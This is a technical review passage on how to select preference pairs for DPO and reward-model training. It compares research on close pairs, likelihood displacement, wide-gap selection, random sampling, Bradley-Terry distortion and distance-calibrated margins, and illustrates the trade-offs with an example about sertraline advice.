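Likelihood displacement is a more technical objection to close pairs. DPO's loss depends only on how much the preferred response's probability has grown relative to the rejected one's. Suppose both start at 0.4. Lowering the preferred response to 0.2 and the rejected one to 0.05 gives a relative gain of log 4, and so the same loss as raising the preferred response to 0.8 and lowering the rejected one to 0.2. But in the first case the pair's combined probability falls from 0.8 to 0.25, and the remaining 0.55 goes to responses that nobody compared.

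The gradient shows when this happens. Let g⁺ be the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make the preferred response more probable, and g⁻ the same for the rejected response. DPO moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻. For a small step, the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to

‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻

The first term is the intended increase, and the second is a side effect of pushing the rejected response down. The side effect is large when the two directions overlap. If g⁺ is (1, 1) and g⁻ is (2, 1), the change is 2 − 3 = −1 for the preferred response and 3 − 5 = −2 for the rejected one. Both responses become less probable, but the gap between them widens, so the loss still falls.

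Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that training a model to prefer one of two similar answers can make the preferred answer much less likely. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In their analysis, the words that gain are those whose internal vectors point in the same direction as the difference between the two answers' vectors. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" can largely cancel their shared negative meaning, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

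They then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two replies and labeled refusals as preferred over non-refusals, using a reward model to break ties. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both replies were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on new prompts.

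To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues devised a similarity score. It has the same form as the expression above, but with the sign reversed and sums of the model's internal vectors in place of g⁺ and g⁻. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again.

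When Razin and colleagues grouped UltraFeedback pairs by the number of edits separating the two responses, that number didn't predict which groups would suffer displacement. Their own score ranked the groups in exactly the order of how much displacement they suffered. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes earlier work suggesting that DPO can lose accuracy when only a few edits separate the responses.

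This is a strong argument against training with DPO on near-duplicates, but a weaker one against tradeoff pairs, whose responses differ in substance. In the refusal experiment, pairs with one refusal and one compliant reply tended to have lower similarity scores than pairs of two refusals or two compliant replies. Comparing a compliant reply with a refusal is therefore safer, even if the labeller finds the choice difficult. Two replies that both give advice about sertraline might still be similar enough inside the model to cause the same problem, so developers would need to check. The problem also doesn't arise when training a separate reward model, because it only scores responses, so training can't shift probability to other responses.

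### Pairs beyond a model's capacity

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that some pairs are too hard for the model being trained. To measure difficulty, they split a dataset in half, train a model with DPO on each half, and record its loss on the half it hasn't seen. They do this for three random splits. A high loss means the models still rank the pair wrongly, or only barely get it right, after learning from similar data. Their method, Selective DPO, discards the harder half of UltraFeedback and trains on the rest, from easiest to hardest.

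The table gives win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO on all pairs: raw / adjusted for length | Selective DPO: raw / adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 12.5% / 15.1% | 28.9% / 27.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% / 18.2% | 25.3% / 24.9% |

The raw gains are about 10 and 16 points, or about 7 and 12 after adjusting for length. In most of the tests, dropping the hard pairs produced the benefit, and the order of the remaining pairs mattered little.

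Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence that model capacity is involved. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes using a smaller dataset of 7,000 pairs. Win rates peaked with the easiest 64% of pairs for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. If the hard pairs were just bad data, larger models should not benefit from training on more of them.

Mislabelling is still part of the explanation. Gao and colleagues judge two of the three hardest examples they print to be mislabelled. In one, the "preferred" reply talks excitedly about the World Cup instead of answering a multiple-choice question. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help, but that would also have made every correct label among them wrong. A more careful test reversed only the labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores, and it raised the raw win rate by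 less than a percentage point.

The Selective DPO examples also show what "hard" means here. A long addition and a translation from Japanese into Filipino were near the limit of what the Mistral model could learn. Each pair has a right answer and a wrong one, and is hard because the model lacks the skill, not because the two answers have competing merits. Difficulty also didn't follow the quality gap, since the gaps in scores from a reward model and from GPT-4 overlapped heavily between easy and hard pairs. Selective DPO is therefore stronger support for matching data to the model than for choosing pairs with wide gaps in a judge's scores.

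Selective DPO also made the Mistral model worse at mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the loss of mathematical pairs and a tendency to give correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

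These results seem to conflict with those of Qi and colleagues, who also ranked pairs by the gap in a DPO-trained model's scores but found that keeping the smallest gaps beat random selection. Gao and colleagues scored pairs with models trained on the same dataset, while Qi and colleagues used a separately trained Llama 3. The baselines also differed. Gao and colleagues compared against the full dataset, while the gains for small gaps were clearest against a random sample of equal size. Finding out which difference matters would require testing both rules on the same model and data.

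### Imitating the winner of a close pair

Discarding close pairs may not be necessary. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, first confirmed that such pairs are bad for DPO. They divided UltraFeedback into three bands by the difference between the two responses' ratings, and trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs from each band. Models trained on bands with wider differences did better on AlpacaEval 2.

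Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO only on pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5. For the remaining 7,387 pairs, it switches to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. This can't cause likelihood displacement, because nothing pushes a response down. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the results on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B were:

| Training | Raw win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
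|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 16.8% | 9.4% |
| Selective DPO | 30.4% | 8.9% |
| MixDPO, imitating pairs with a difference below 0.5 | 36.7% | 14.4% |
| MixDPO, imitating pairs with a difference below 1 | 25.5% | 6.5% |
| MixDPO, imitating pairs with a difference below 1.5 | 2.6% | 3.8% |

The improvement depends on treating only the closest pairs this way. When about half the dataset counted as hard, the model did far worse than with ordinary DPO. Even the best version scored lower than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark (16.6% versus 20.4%).

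The table also weakens the case for Selective DPO. In this rerun, its advantage over ordinary DPO disappeared once the win rate was adjusted for length, which suggests that much of its raw gain came from longer answers.

MixDPO only partly supports the use of close pairs, because its experiment shows that the winning responses are worth keeping but not that the comparisons are. Imitation never uses the rejected response, so the model gets no direct evidence about why one response beat the other. If the fuller explanation about sertraline narrowly beat the more cautious reply, the model would learn to write the fuller explanation, but not that the choice was close or what considerations it outweighed.

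### The difference as the lesson

The arguments so far concern the problems with small gaps, but a gap may also be useful in itself. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than what it already writes.

The simplest experiment measured how many bold section headings a model used. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 per response. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1. Training on pairs in which both responses had three headings left it almost unchanged, at 6.1.

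The same approach worked at a realistic scale. Geng and colleagues started from an intermediate version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. They trained it to prefer the responses of a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to those of one with 1.5 billion, without checking which response in each pair was better. The larger Qwen model itself averaged only 57.5, but the trained model reached 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's original preference data, which relied on much stronger models and on GPT-4o as a judge, gave 63.0.

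Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model in which two weak teachers label data for a stronger student. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. Because the better teacher is closer to the truth, this direction points partly towards the truth, even if both teachers know less than the student. The teachers' mistakes also affect the direction, but when there are many parameters, they rarely match the student's, so the student tends to improve if training stops in time.

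Geng and colleagues paired Qwen models of seven sizes in all 21 combinations and had GPT-4o rate their responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the average difference in rating up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off, so the experiment supports having a large enough gap, but not seeking the largest one. Two combinations left the model worse than before training. In both, the preferred responses came from the largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, and the rejected ones came from another strong model, with 32 or 14 billion. Both the preferred and rejected responses became less probable, which looks like likelihood displacement. When both responses are much better than anything the model writes, DPO may be teaching it to avoid good behaviour.

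The heading experiment also shows a weakness of one-sided pairs. Someone who prefers three headings to two may want as many as possible, or may think three is ideal. The pairs showed the model that more headings were better, but not how many were too many. To teach a limit, the data would also need pairs in which fewer headings win, such as five over eight. The same problem could arise with caution if the more cautious reply won every comparison, because the labels would contain no evidence that a reply can be too cautious.

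### Choosing pairs for a wide gap

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared choosing pairs with wide quality gaps to other ways of choosing pairs. For each UltraFeedback prompt, 30 open models from 12 families wrote candidate responses. A reward model estimated each response's score and how uncertain that estimate was, and a selection rule used these estimates to pick two responses. A language model then judged which was better by averaging its ratings of each for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The reward model learned from each batch of labels before the rule picked the next pairs.

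Melikidze and colleagues trained two models on each dataset, a policy (with DPO) and a reward model, both starting from the same Tülu 3 model. The policy's score is its average on four benchmarks, and the reward model's is its score on RewardBench 2. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and they started at 0.506 for the policy and 0.290 for the reward model.

| Rule | Pair selected | Gain in policy score | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
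|---|---|---|---|
| RANDOM | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| INFOMAX | The pair whose outcome is most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | The top response from each of two random draws of plausible scores | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DELTAQWEN | Always a large Qwen 3 model over a small one, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DRTS | The top response from one draw and the bottom response from another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
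| DELTAUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the policy score and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as significant. All three rules that seek wide gaps produced significantly better policies than random selection did. With DRTS or DELTAUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better policies than 60,000 randomly selected pairs. DTS did worse than random selection on both measures. It is good at finding strong responses but often pairs two of them, and Melikidze and colleagues conclude that such pairs give a weak training signal.

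However, the four policy benchmarks provide little evidence about tradeoffs. GSM8K problems have one right answer. IFEval checks whether replies follow instructions that a simple program can verify, such as a word limit. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and in AlpacaEval 2 a judge picks the better of two replies overall. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for about two-thirds of DELTAQWEN's lead over random selection. Evidence about preference boundaries comes from separate tests.

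DELTAQWEN produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model, well behind random selection. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since every pair compares responses from the same two Qwen models. A reward model could fit such data by learning to recognise the larger model's style, which would be little help in judging other models' responses. DRTS and DELTAUCB, which draw on all 30 models, produced both good policies and good reward models.

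Some of the advantage is also specific to DPO. When Melikidze and colleagues trained policies with IPO and SimPO, two related methods with different losses, DELTAQWEN's performance dropped significantly. DRTS and DELTAUCB stayed among the best and needed the fewest pairs. Random selection did much better than it had with DPO, though only with large datasets.

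## The case for broad random sampling

Selecting pairs by their reward gap, whether large or small, takes extra computation and narrows the range of comparisons that a model learns from. People who favour random sampling argue that this selection adds little and that a narrow range of comparisons can distort the scores. The evidence that selection adds little comes mainly from one study of one selection rule. The argument about distortion is mathematical and applies more widely, but it is a stronger argument for using varied pairs than for choosing them at random.

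### Random pairs versus active selection

Researchers have proposed many rules for active selection, and Zhao and Jun cite ten papers on the subject from 2023 to 2025. Oh and colleagues tested one rule in online DPO, where the policy generates new responses during training and a judge labels pairs of them. They trained four open models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, for harmlessness, helpfulness or general instruction following. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, to three versions of GPT-5.

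The win rate here is how often a judge prefers the trained model's replies to those of the same model before DPO. Random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The table shows some of the results, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Task | Judge | Model | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
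| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% ± 0.1 | 49.0% ± 0.9 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% ± 1.2 | 66.4% ± 1.0 |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% ± 3.2 | 61.5% ± 1.7 |
| Instructions | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% ± 22.4 | 61.5% ± 7.0 |

Selection also lengthened each cycle of labelling and training from 9 seconds to 181. The delay matters most when labels are cheap. If a doctor had to judge each pair of replies about sertraline, three minutes of computing would be worth spending on a more useful pair, but here the selected pairs weren't reliably more useful. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own responses are already varied enough for it to learn well from random pairs.

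Selection did seem to prevent some failures. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With selected pairs, it barely changed. The large spread between runs suggests that one run in three collapsed while the others were fine. But Llama-3.2-3B collapsed similarly with selected pairs on the instruction task, so three runs per combination are too few to show that selection prevents the problem.

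These collapses also show that a high win rate doesn't guarantee useful replies. In one Gemma-2B run, every sampled reply was empty by step 500, yet the trained model won more than 70% of comparisons scored by a safety reward model.

The rule that Oh and colleagues tested picks the prompts where the policy is least certain what to write (those with the highest entropy), then the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's own scores. All those gaps are zero when training starts, so the first choices are close to arbitrary. The study is therefore evidence against only one way of seeking wide gaps, and it did not test near ties or tradeoff pairs. It also doesn't contradict the success of wide gaps in ActiveUltraFeedback, which measured the gaps with a separate reward model.

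### When no single score fits

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response one score, which works only if the odds multiply. If people choose A over B by 2 to 1 and B over C by 2 to 1, they must choose A over C by 4 to 1. A group of people with different priorities may not choose this way.

Suppose three labellers rank three replies about sertraline. Reply A explains how to lower the dose, B sends the user to their doctor, and C does a little of both. Their rankings, from best to worst, are C, A, B; B, C, A; and A, B, C. Each labeller is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the same structure. The scores that best fit these labels depend on which pairs the labellers see.

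| Pairs labelled | Fitted order | Prediction for the missing pair | What the labellers would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | A over C, 80% | A over C, 33% |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | B over A, 80% | B over A, 33% |
| C–A and A–B | C, A, B | C over B, 80% | C over B, 33% |
| All three equally often | Three-way tie | None missing | – |

Any of the three replies can rank first, depending on which pair is missing. Showing a pair less often has a similar effect. If labellers see C–A a tenth as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted scores still imply a 74% probability that A is preferred to C.

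Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training a reward model minimizes the mismatch between people's choice probabilities and the model's, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If one set of scores can match every probability, the weights make no difference once there are enough labels. Otherwise, the weights determine which pairs the model fits poorly.

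Munos and colleagues prove that whenever no set of scores fits the preferences exactly, changing how often each response appears can change the learned scores. At the best fit, a response's predicted average win rate against the sampled responses equals its real one. Sampling one opponent more often shifts that average, so the scores have to shift too. They propose replacing the reward model with one that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. Such a model can represent cyclic preferences, and it depends much less on which pairs it was trained on.

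Random sampling doesn't escape this problem, because it also weights pairs, by how often some model writes each response. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, construct cases where this weighting goes badly wrong. In one such case, with illustrative numbers, 97% of users value response A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with differences in value multiplied by 5. A beats C 3.2% of the time, and B beats C 3.6% of the time. B therefore gets a higher score than A if nearly every comparison includes C, even though users would choose A over B 71% of the time.

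This causes harm if the policy's reference model almost never writes C. The penalty for moving away from the reference then limits the policy to A and B, and training pushes it towards B, even though B's average value to users is 0.03, compared with 0.19 for A.

In this example each pair consists of two independent random draws, so independence alone doesn't protect users. Gölz and colleagues prove that independence does bound the loss of average value when nothing limits how far the policy can move. Some ways of drawing a pair's two responses together make the loss unbounded. Best-versus-worst pairing also draws them together, but that alone doesn't make its loss unbounded. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can get when the pairs come from the reference model itself, which is close to what many developers do.

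### Links between responses

Choosing only extreme pairs can also leave too few links between responses. For example, five responses to one prompt can be drawn as points on a graph, from A (the best) to E (the worst), with a line joining any two that labellers compare. If labellers compare only A and E, the graph has four separate pieces (the linked pair A and E, then B, C and D alone), and the labels provide no evidence about where B, C and D rank.

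The Fiedler value is a standard measure of how well connected a graph is, an eigenvalue that is zero when the graph is disconnected. The table gives this value for different sets of pairs among the five responses, with the same total number of labels spread evenly over each set.

| Pairs labelled | Fiedler value |
|---|---|
| All ten pairs | 0.50 |
| A with each of the others | 0.25 |
| Neighbours only: A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E | 0.10 |
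| Best versus worst only: A–E | 0 |

Comparing only the closest pairs also works poorly, because the estimated gap between A and E is then the sum of four estimated gaps between neighbours, and their errors add up. Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in the learned scores. The bound is inversely proportional to a general version of this measure, which they call connectivity.

Real reward models don't learn a separate score for every response. They can infer something about a response from similar responses to other prompts, so a missing comparison may do no harm. When the score is a weighted sum of features, connectivity measures how well the comparisons cover the combination of features they cover worst. Han and colleagues' criterion measures something closely related. In a test with 16 artificial items and a small neural network, making the rejected responses very easy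 or very hard to beat lowered connectivity. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

Best-versus-worst pairing depends on N, the number of responses to choose from, and so does a variant that pairs the best response with a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, examines the choice of N. A larger N widens the gaps between the learned scores, so small errors are less likely to reverse a ranking, but it also concentrates the comparisons on fewer pairs. Suppose each of the N draws is equally likely to be any of the five responses above, and the best draw is always paired with the worst. With two draws, every pair makes up 10% of the comparisons, but with eight, A–E makes up 68% and each pair of neighbours less than 0.1%.

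The choice of N also affects how strong a preference appears. When the rejected response is a separate random draw, and no single response is very likely, the fitted gap between responses A and B is approximately

(N − 1) × log(F(A) / F(B))

where F is the share of the model's responses that are no better than the one in question. If A is better than 90% of responses and B is better than 45%, the fitted chance of preferring A is 67% when N is 2 and 99% when N is 8. The order is right in both cases, but the apparent strength of the preference depends on the recipe. A policy trained on those scores would move further from its reference model in the second case.

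Pukdee and colleagues' experiments give random pairing only qualified support. On artificial data, pairs made from two draws did at least as well as pairs made from more draws once there were 8,192 pairs, and with 131,072 pairs they beat those made from eight draws by up to 10 percentage points. With real prompts and responses written by Llama 3.1 8B, pairs made from two draws never did better than pairs made from more. There, 2,048 pairs made from 16 draws each were as good as 8,192 pairs made from two. Using 16 draws required a quarter as many pairs but twice as many responses, and finding the best of 16 takes more judging than finding the better of two.

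*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives a different reason to avoid extreme pairs. Its upper bound on the error in an estimated reward gap includes the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is roughly the chance that the labeller picks the first response. This factor is 4 when the labeller is equally likely to pick either response and about 57 when their rewards differ by 4, so the paper recommends comparing responses that are relatively close in reward.

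A random sample still depends on where the responses come from. Pukdee and colleagues changed the mix of responses before forming pairs, and tested the resulting reward models on safety data. Adding more low-scoring responses improved accuracy the most, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. The researchers attribute this to mediocre responses, which fall between harmful and acceptable ones and so widen the gap the model learns between the two. A careful model may seldom write such responses, and random samples from it can miss some values entirely.

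### Pairs that help one model and harm another

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that whether a pair is good depends on the model being trained. Using any fixed rule to choose pairs means assuming that a good pair is good for every model. They estimate a pair's influence by comparing the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters with the direction that would most reduce the model's loss on a separate validation set. The more these directions agree, the higher the pair's influence.

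Zhang and colleagues sorted 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs by influence, divided them into thirds, and continued training two small models on each third. The lowest third made the models worse on new pairs. The highest third helped at first, then led to overfitting. The middle third gave steady improvement, so the researchers discard both extremes, a method they call the truncated influence function.

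Because influence depends on the model's current parameters, the selected pairs vary from model to model. The selections overlapped more within a model family than across families. The same filter can therefore help one model and hurt another. On Vicuna-Bench, a filter based on GPT-4's scores raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 73.8% with all the data to 80.3%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 62.1% to 52.2%. Vicuna-Bench has only 80 questions, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

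This is evidence against fixed rules, but it doesn't make random sampling the best choice. Calculating influence takes about ten hours for 5,000 pairs and a model with 1 billion parameters, so Zhang and colleagues developed an approximation that takes five minutes. It keeps a pair only if the gap in the policy's own scores and the drop in the pair's loss when the model trains on the validation set both fall in their middle ranges. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval against each model before preference training.

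| Model | All pairs | Random 64% | 64% chosen for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.4% | 75.9% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.9% | 64.1% | 71.5% |

Randomly discarding a third of the data did little harm to the results, but selection fitted to the model did much better. For the fitted selection, Zhang and colleagues tuned the cut-offs and kept between 52% and 64% of the pairs, depending on the model. Tuning takes extra training runs, which a random sample doesn't need.

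## The case that what the responses differ on matters most

Choosing pairs by the gap between their scores, large or small, relies on a single score that usually combines several ratings. The judge in ActiveUltraFeedback, for example, averaged four. Suppose a judge rates two replies about sertraline on explanation and caution. It gives one reply 5 for explanation and 2 for caution, and the other 2 for explanation and 5 for caution. Both average 3.5, so the gap is zero, just as it would be for two identical replies.

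A model can only learn from a pair about the ways the two responses differ, so developers should first decide which differences they want labels on. This suggests that closeness is the wrong thing to select for. Two large experiments support this view, and both found that ordinary comparison data contain little variation in values. The view's main weakness is that somebody has to know which differences matter.

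### What an average hides

Subtracting one reply's ratings from the other's, quality by quality, gives (3, −3) for the pair above and (0, 0) for identical replies. For any number of qualities,

average squared difference = (average difference)² + variance of the differences

The average difference is the gap between the overall scores. The variance is the part that the overall scores throw away.

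| Pair | Differences (explanation, caution) | Gap | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced tradeoff | (3, −3) | 0 | 9 |
| Unbalanced tradeoff | (4, −2) | 1 | 9 |
| One-sided, even | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| One-sided, uneven | (4, 0) | 2 | 4 |

The unbalanced tradeoff has as much variance as the balanced one, but a filter that keeps only the pairs with the smallest gaps could drop it. High variance doesn't prove that a pair involves a tradeoff, as the (4, 0) pair shows. A pair involves a tradeoff when its differences have opposite signs, which is easy to check in any dataset that keeps the separate ratings.

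Separate ratings cover only the qualities that somebody thought to rate. An essay in favour of the death penalty and an essay against it could be equally truthful, honest, helpful and faithful to the prompt. The differences between their ratings on these four qualities would then be zero, even though the essays take opposite positions.

### Four causes of a small gap

A pair can have a small gap for at least four reasons, which call for different treatment.

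| Cause | Example | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | Two wordings of "don't stop suddenly" | Drop the pair |
| Balanced tradeoff | A fuller explanation against a more cautious reply | Keep the pair and label it carefully |
| Noisy scoring | A sound reply and a false one that the judge scored equally by mistake | Score the pair again |
| A difference the trained model can't see yet | The model doesn't know that stopping sertraline suddenly can cause dizziness, so it scores a true reply and a false one equally | Keep the pair, since its label is clear and teaches something new |

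Qi and colleagues describe small-gap pairs as boundary cases, where the model is uncertain which response is better. They support this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks when the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. But two wordings of the same answer can also produce a 50% chance, so high entropy doesn't distinguish them from a boundary case.

Researchers use at least six measures to decide which pairs are close or difficult. The next table lists the reading each one should give, based on how it works.

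| Measure | Near-duplicate | Balanced tradeoff | Noisy scoring | Difference the model can't see yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in a judge's overall ratings | Small | Small | Small, but may change on a second rating | Large |
| Gap in a reward model's scores | Small | Small | Small, but another reward model may differ | Large |
| Gap in the policy's own scores (the implicit DPO gap) | Small | Small | Not affected by the judge's errors | Small |
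| Validation loss, after training on other pairs | About 0.69 | About 0.69 if labellers split evenly | High if the label is wrong | Low if the other pairs teach the difference, otherwise 0.69 or more |
| Disagreement among several reward models | Low | High until the data settle how the merits weigh against each other | Often high | Low if they all see the difference |
| Text distance, such as the number of edits | Small | Usually large | Either | Usually large |

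None of these measures separates all four causes, but some combinations do better. If a judge's scores for two responses are far apart and the policy's own scores are close, that suggests the model has yet to learn the difference. If the judge's scores are also close, text distance helps separate near-duplicates from tradeoffs. A second judge can expose a scoring error, but two judges with different priorities will also disagree about a tradeoff.

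Text distance is a flawed measure because "stop today" and "don't stop today" differ by only one word but have opposite meanings. Validation loss can't distinguish mislabeled pairs from pairs that are too hard for the model, and Gao and colleagues found both among their hardest pairs. Qi and colleagues mention SDPO, a method that already combines two measures, the policy's margin and the reward model's uncertainty.

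### Wanted and unwanted differences

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, combine a reward gap with distance. They reason that two responses differ in some ways that developers want a model to learn, such as correctness, and in others that they don't, such as the use of emojis. The best pairs would have many differences of the first kind and few of the second. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin, is

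DCRM = (σ(reward gap) − 0.5) / (edit distance + log-probability difference + 1)

The reward gap, which comes from a separate reward model, represents the wanted differences between two responses. The edit distance counts the word fragments that would have to change to turn one response into the other. The log-probability difference measures how much more likely the reference model is to write one response than the other. Together, these last two measures represent all the differences, wanted or not.

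Suppose one pair has a reward gap of 0.04, an edit distance of 500 and a log-probability difference of 100. Its DCRM is about 0.000017. A second pair has a smaller reward gap of 0.03, but its edit distance is only 300 and its log-probability difference is only 30. Its DCRM is about 0.000023, so it ranks higher.

Huang and Goyal built several datasets from the same 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and used DPO to train small models on each. The table shows the models' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

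| Training pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Best and worst of five responses by the model itself | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Best and worst of five by Gemma 2 9B | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Best and worst of five by Mistral 7B | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| One by Gemma and one by Mistral, with a reward model choosing the winner | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| The same Gemma and Mistral pairs, with Gemma always the winner | 13.3% | 10.3% |

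Datasets with a higher average DCRM tended to produce larger gains. The correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Greater distances between paired responses tended to go with smaller gains. The correlations were −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the difference in log-probability. These are only correlations, and the datasets also differed in which model wrote the responses, which could affect training in other ways.

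Selecting pairs by DCRM is a better test. From existing responses to each prompt, Huang and Goyal chose the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the pair with the widest gap. With the models' own responses, this raised Llama 3.2's win rate from 22.8% to 24.8% but left Llama 2's at 22.4%. With Gemma and Mistral responses, Llama 3.2's win rate rose from 20.0% to 24.5% and Llama 2's from 14.1% to 16.8%. Huang and Goyal acknowledge that this second comparison is less fair, because the DCRM method could choose from several responses per model and the old method had only one from each.

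Removing the reward gap from the formula made the method pick pairs that barely differed, and Llama 2's win rate fell from 22.4% to 14.8%. Removing the edit distance instead raised the win rate to 24.0% but worsened results on two other chat benchmarks. So the reward gap clearly matters, but the evidence for each distance on its own is weak.

The last two rows of the table give more direct support to the idea that models learn whatever their pairs differ on, because they use the same responses and change only the labels. Always preferring Gemma's response reversed the reward model's choice in roughly 30% of pairs and made Gemma's habits, such as using more emojis, a consistent feature of the winners. The trained models picked up these habits. Always preferring the stronger model had worked well for Geng and colleagues, but they compared two sizes of Qwen, which probably write in more similar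 styles than Gemma and Mistral do.

To see what the models had learned, Huang and Goyal asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between the two responses in a pair. They used 200 training pairs from each dataset and 200 pairs of answers written before and after training. They counted a difference as wanted if it concerned one of 11 relevant qualities, such as helpfulness, and favoured the preferred or later response. In Llama 2's answers, 28.7% of the changes were wanted when the reward model chose the winners, compared with 18.8% when Gemma always won. When they looked more closely at Llama 2 trained on its own responses, they found that the kinds of difference common in the training pairs were also common among the changes in its answers.

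DCRM is much less useful for finding tradeoffs. If the merits of two responses balance exactly, the reward gap is zero and so is the DCRM, just as it is for two identical responses. When the gap is close to zero, DCRM can even rank near-duplicates above tradeoffs. For example, a tradeoff pair with a gap of 0.04 and a total distance of 450 scores lower than a near-duplicate pair with a gap of 0.004 and a total distance of 33. The measure is better seen as an improvement on choosing pairs with wide reward gaps, because it gives high scores to pairs in which one response is clearly better and little else changes.

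### Pairs that differ in values

A reward gap also can't show whether two responses express different values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined how training changes models' stances on contested topics. They gathered 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. A model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications, with 92% agreement.

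Supervised fine-tuning came first and did the most to set the models' stances. Fine-tuning Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. Nearly all of that change came in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 0.15. These results reflected the training data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

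Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on UltraFeedback and on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons. The stances changed much less, and the researchers suspected that the value gap in these datasets was too small. They measured this gap as the straight-line distance between the two responses' stance probabilities. If one response has probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for support, neutrality and opposition, and the other has 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the distance is about 0.14. The greatest possible distance is 1.41, between a fully supportive response and a fully opposed one. In both datasets, the two responses in most pairs were very close by this measure and differed mainly in length, tone and style.

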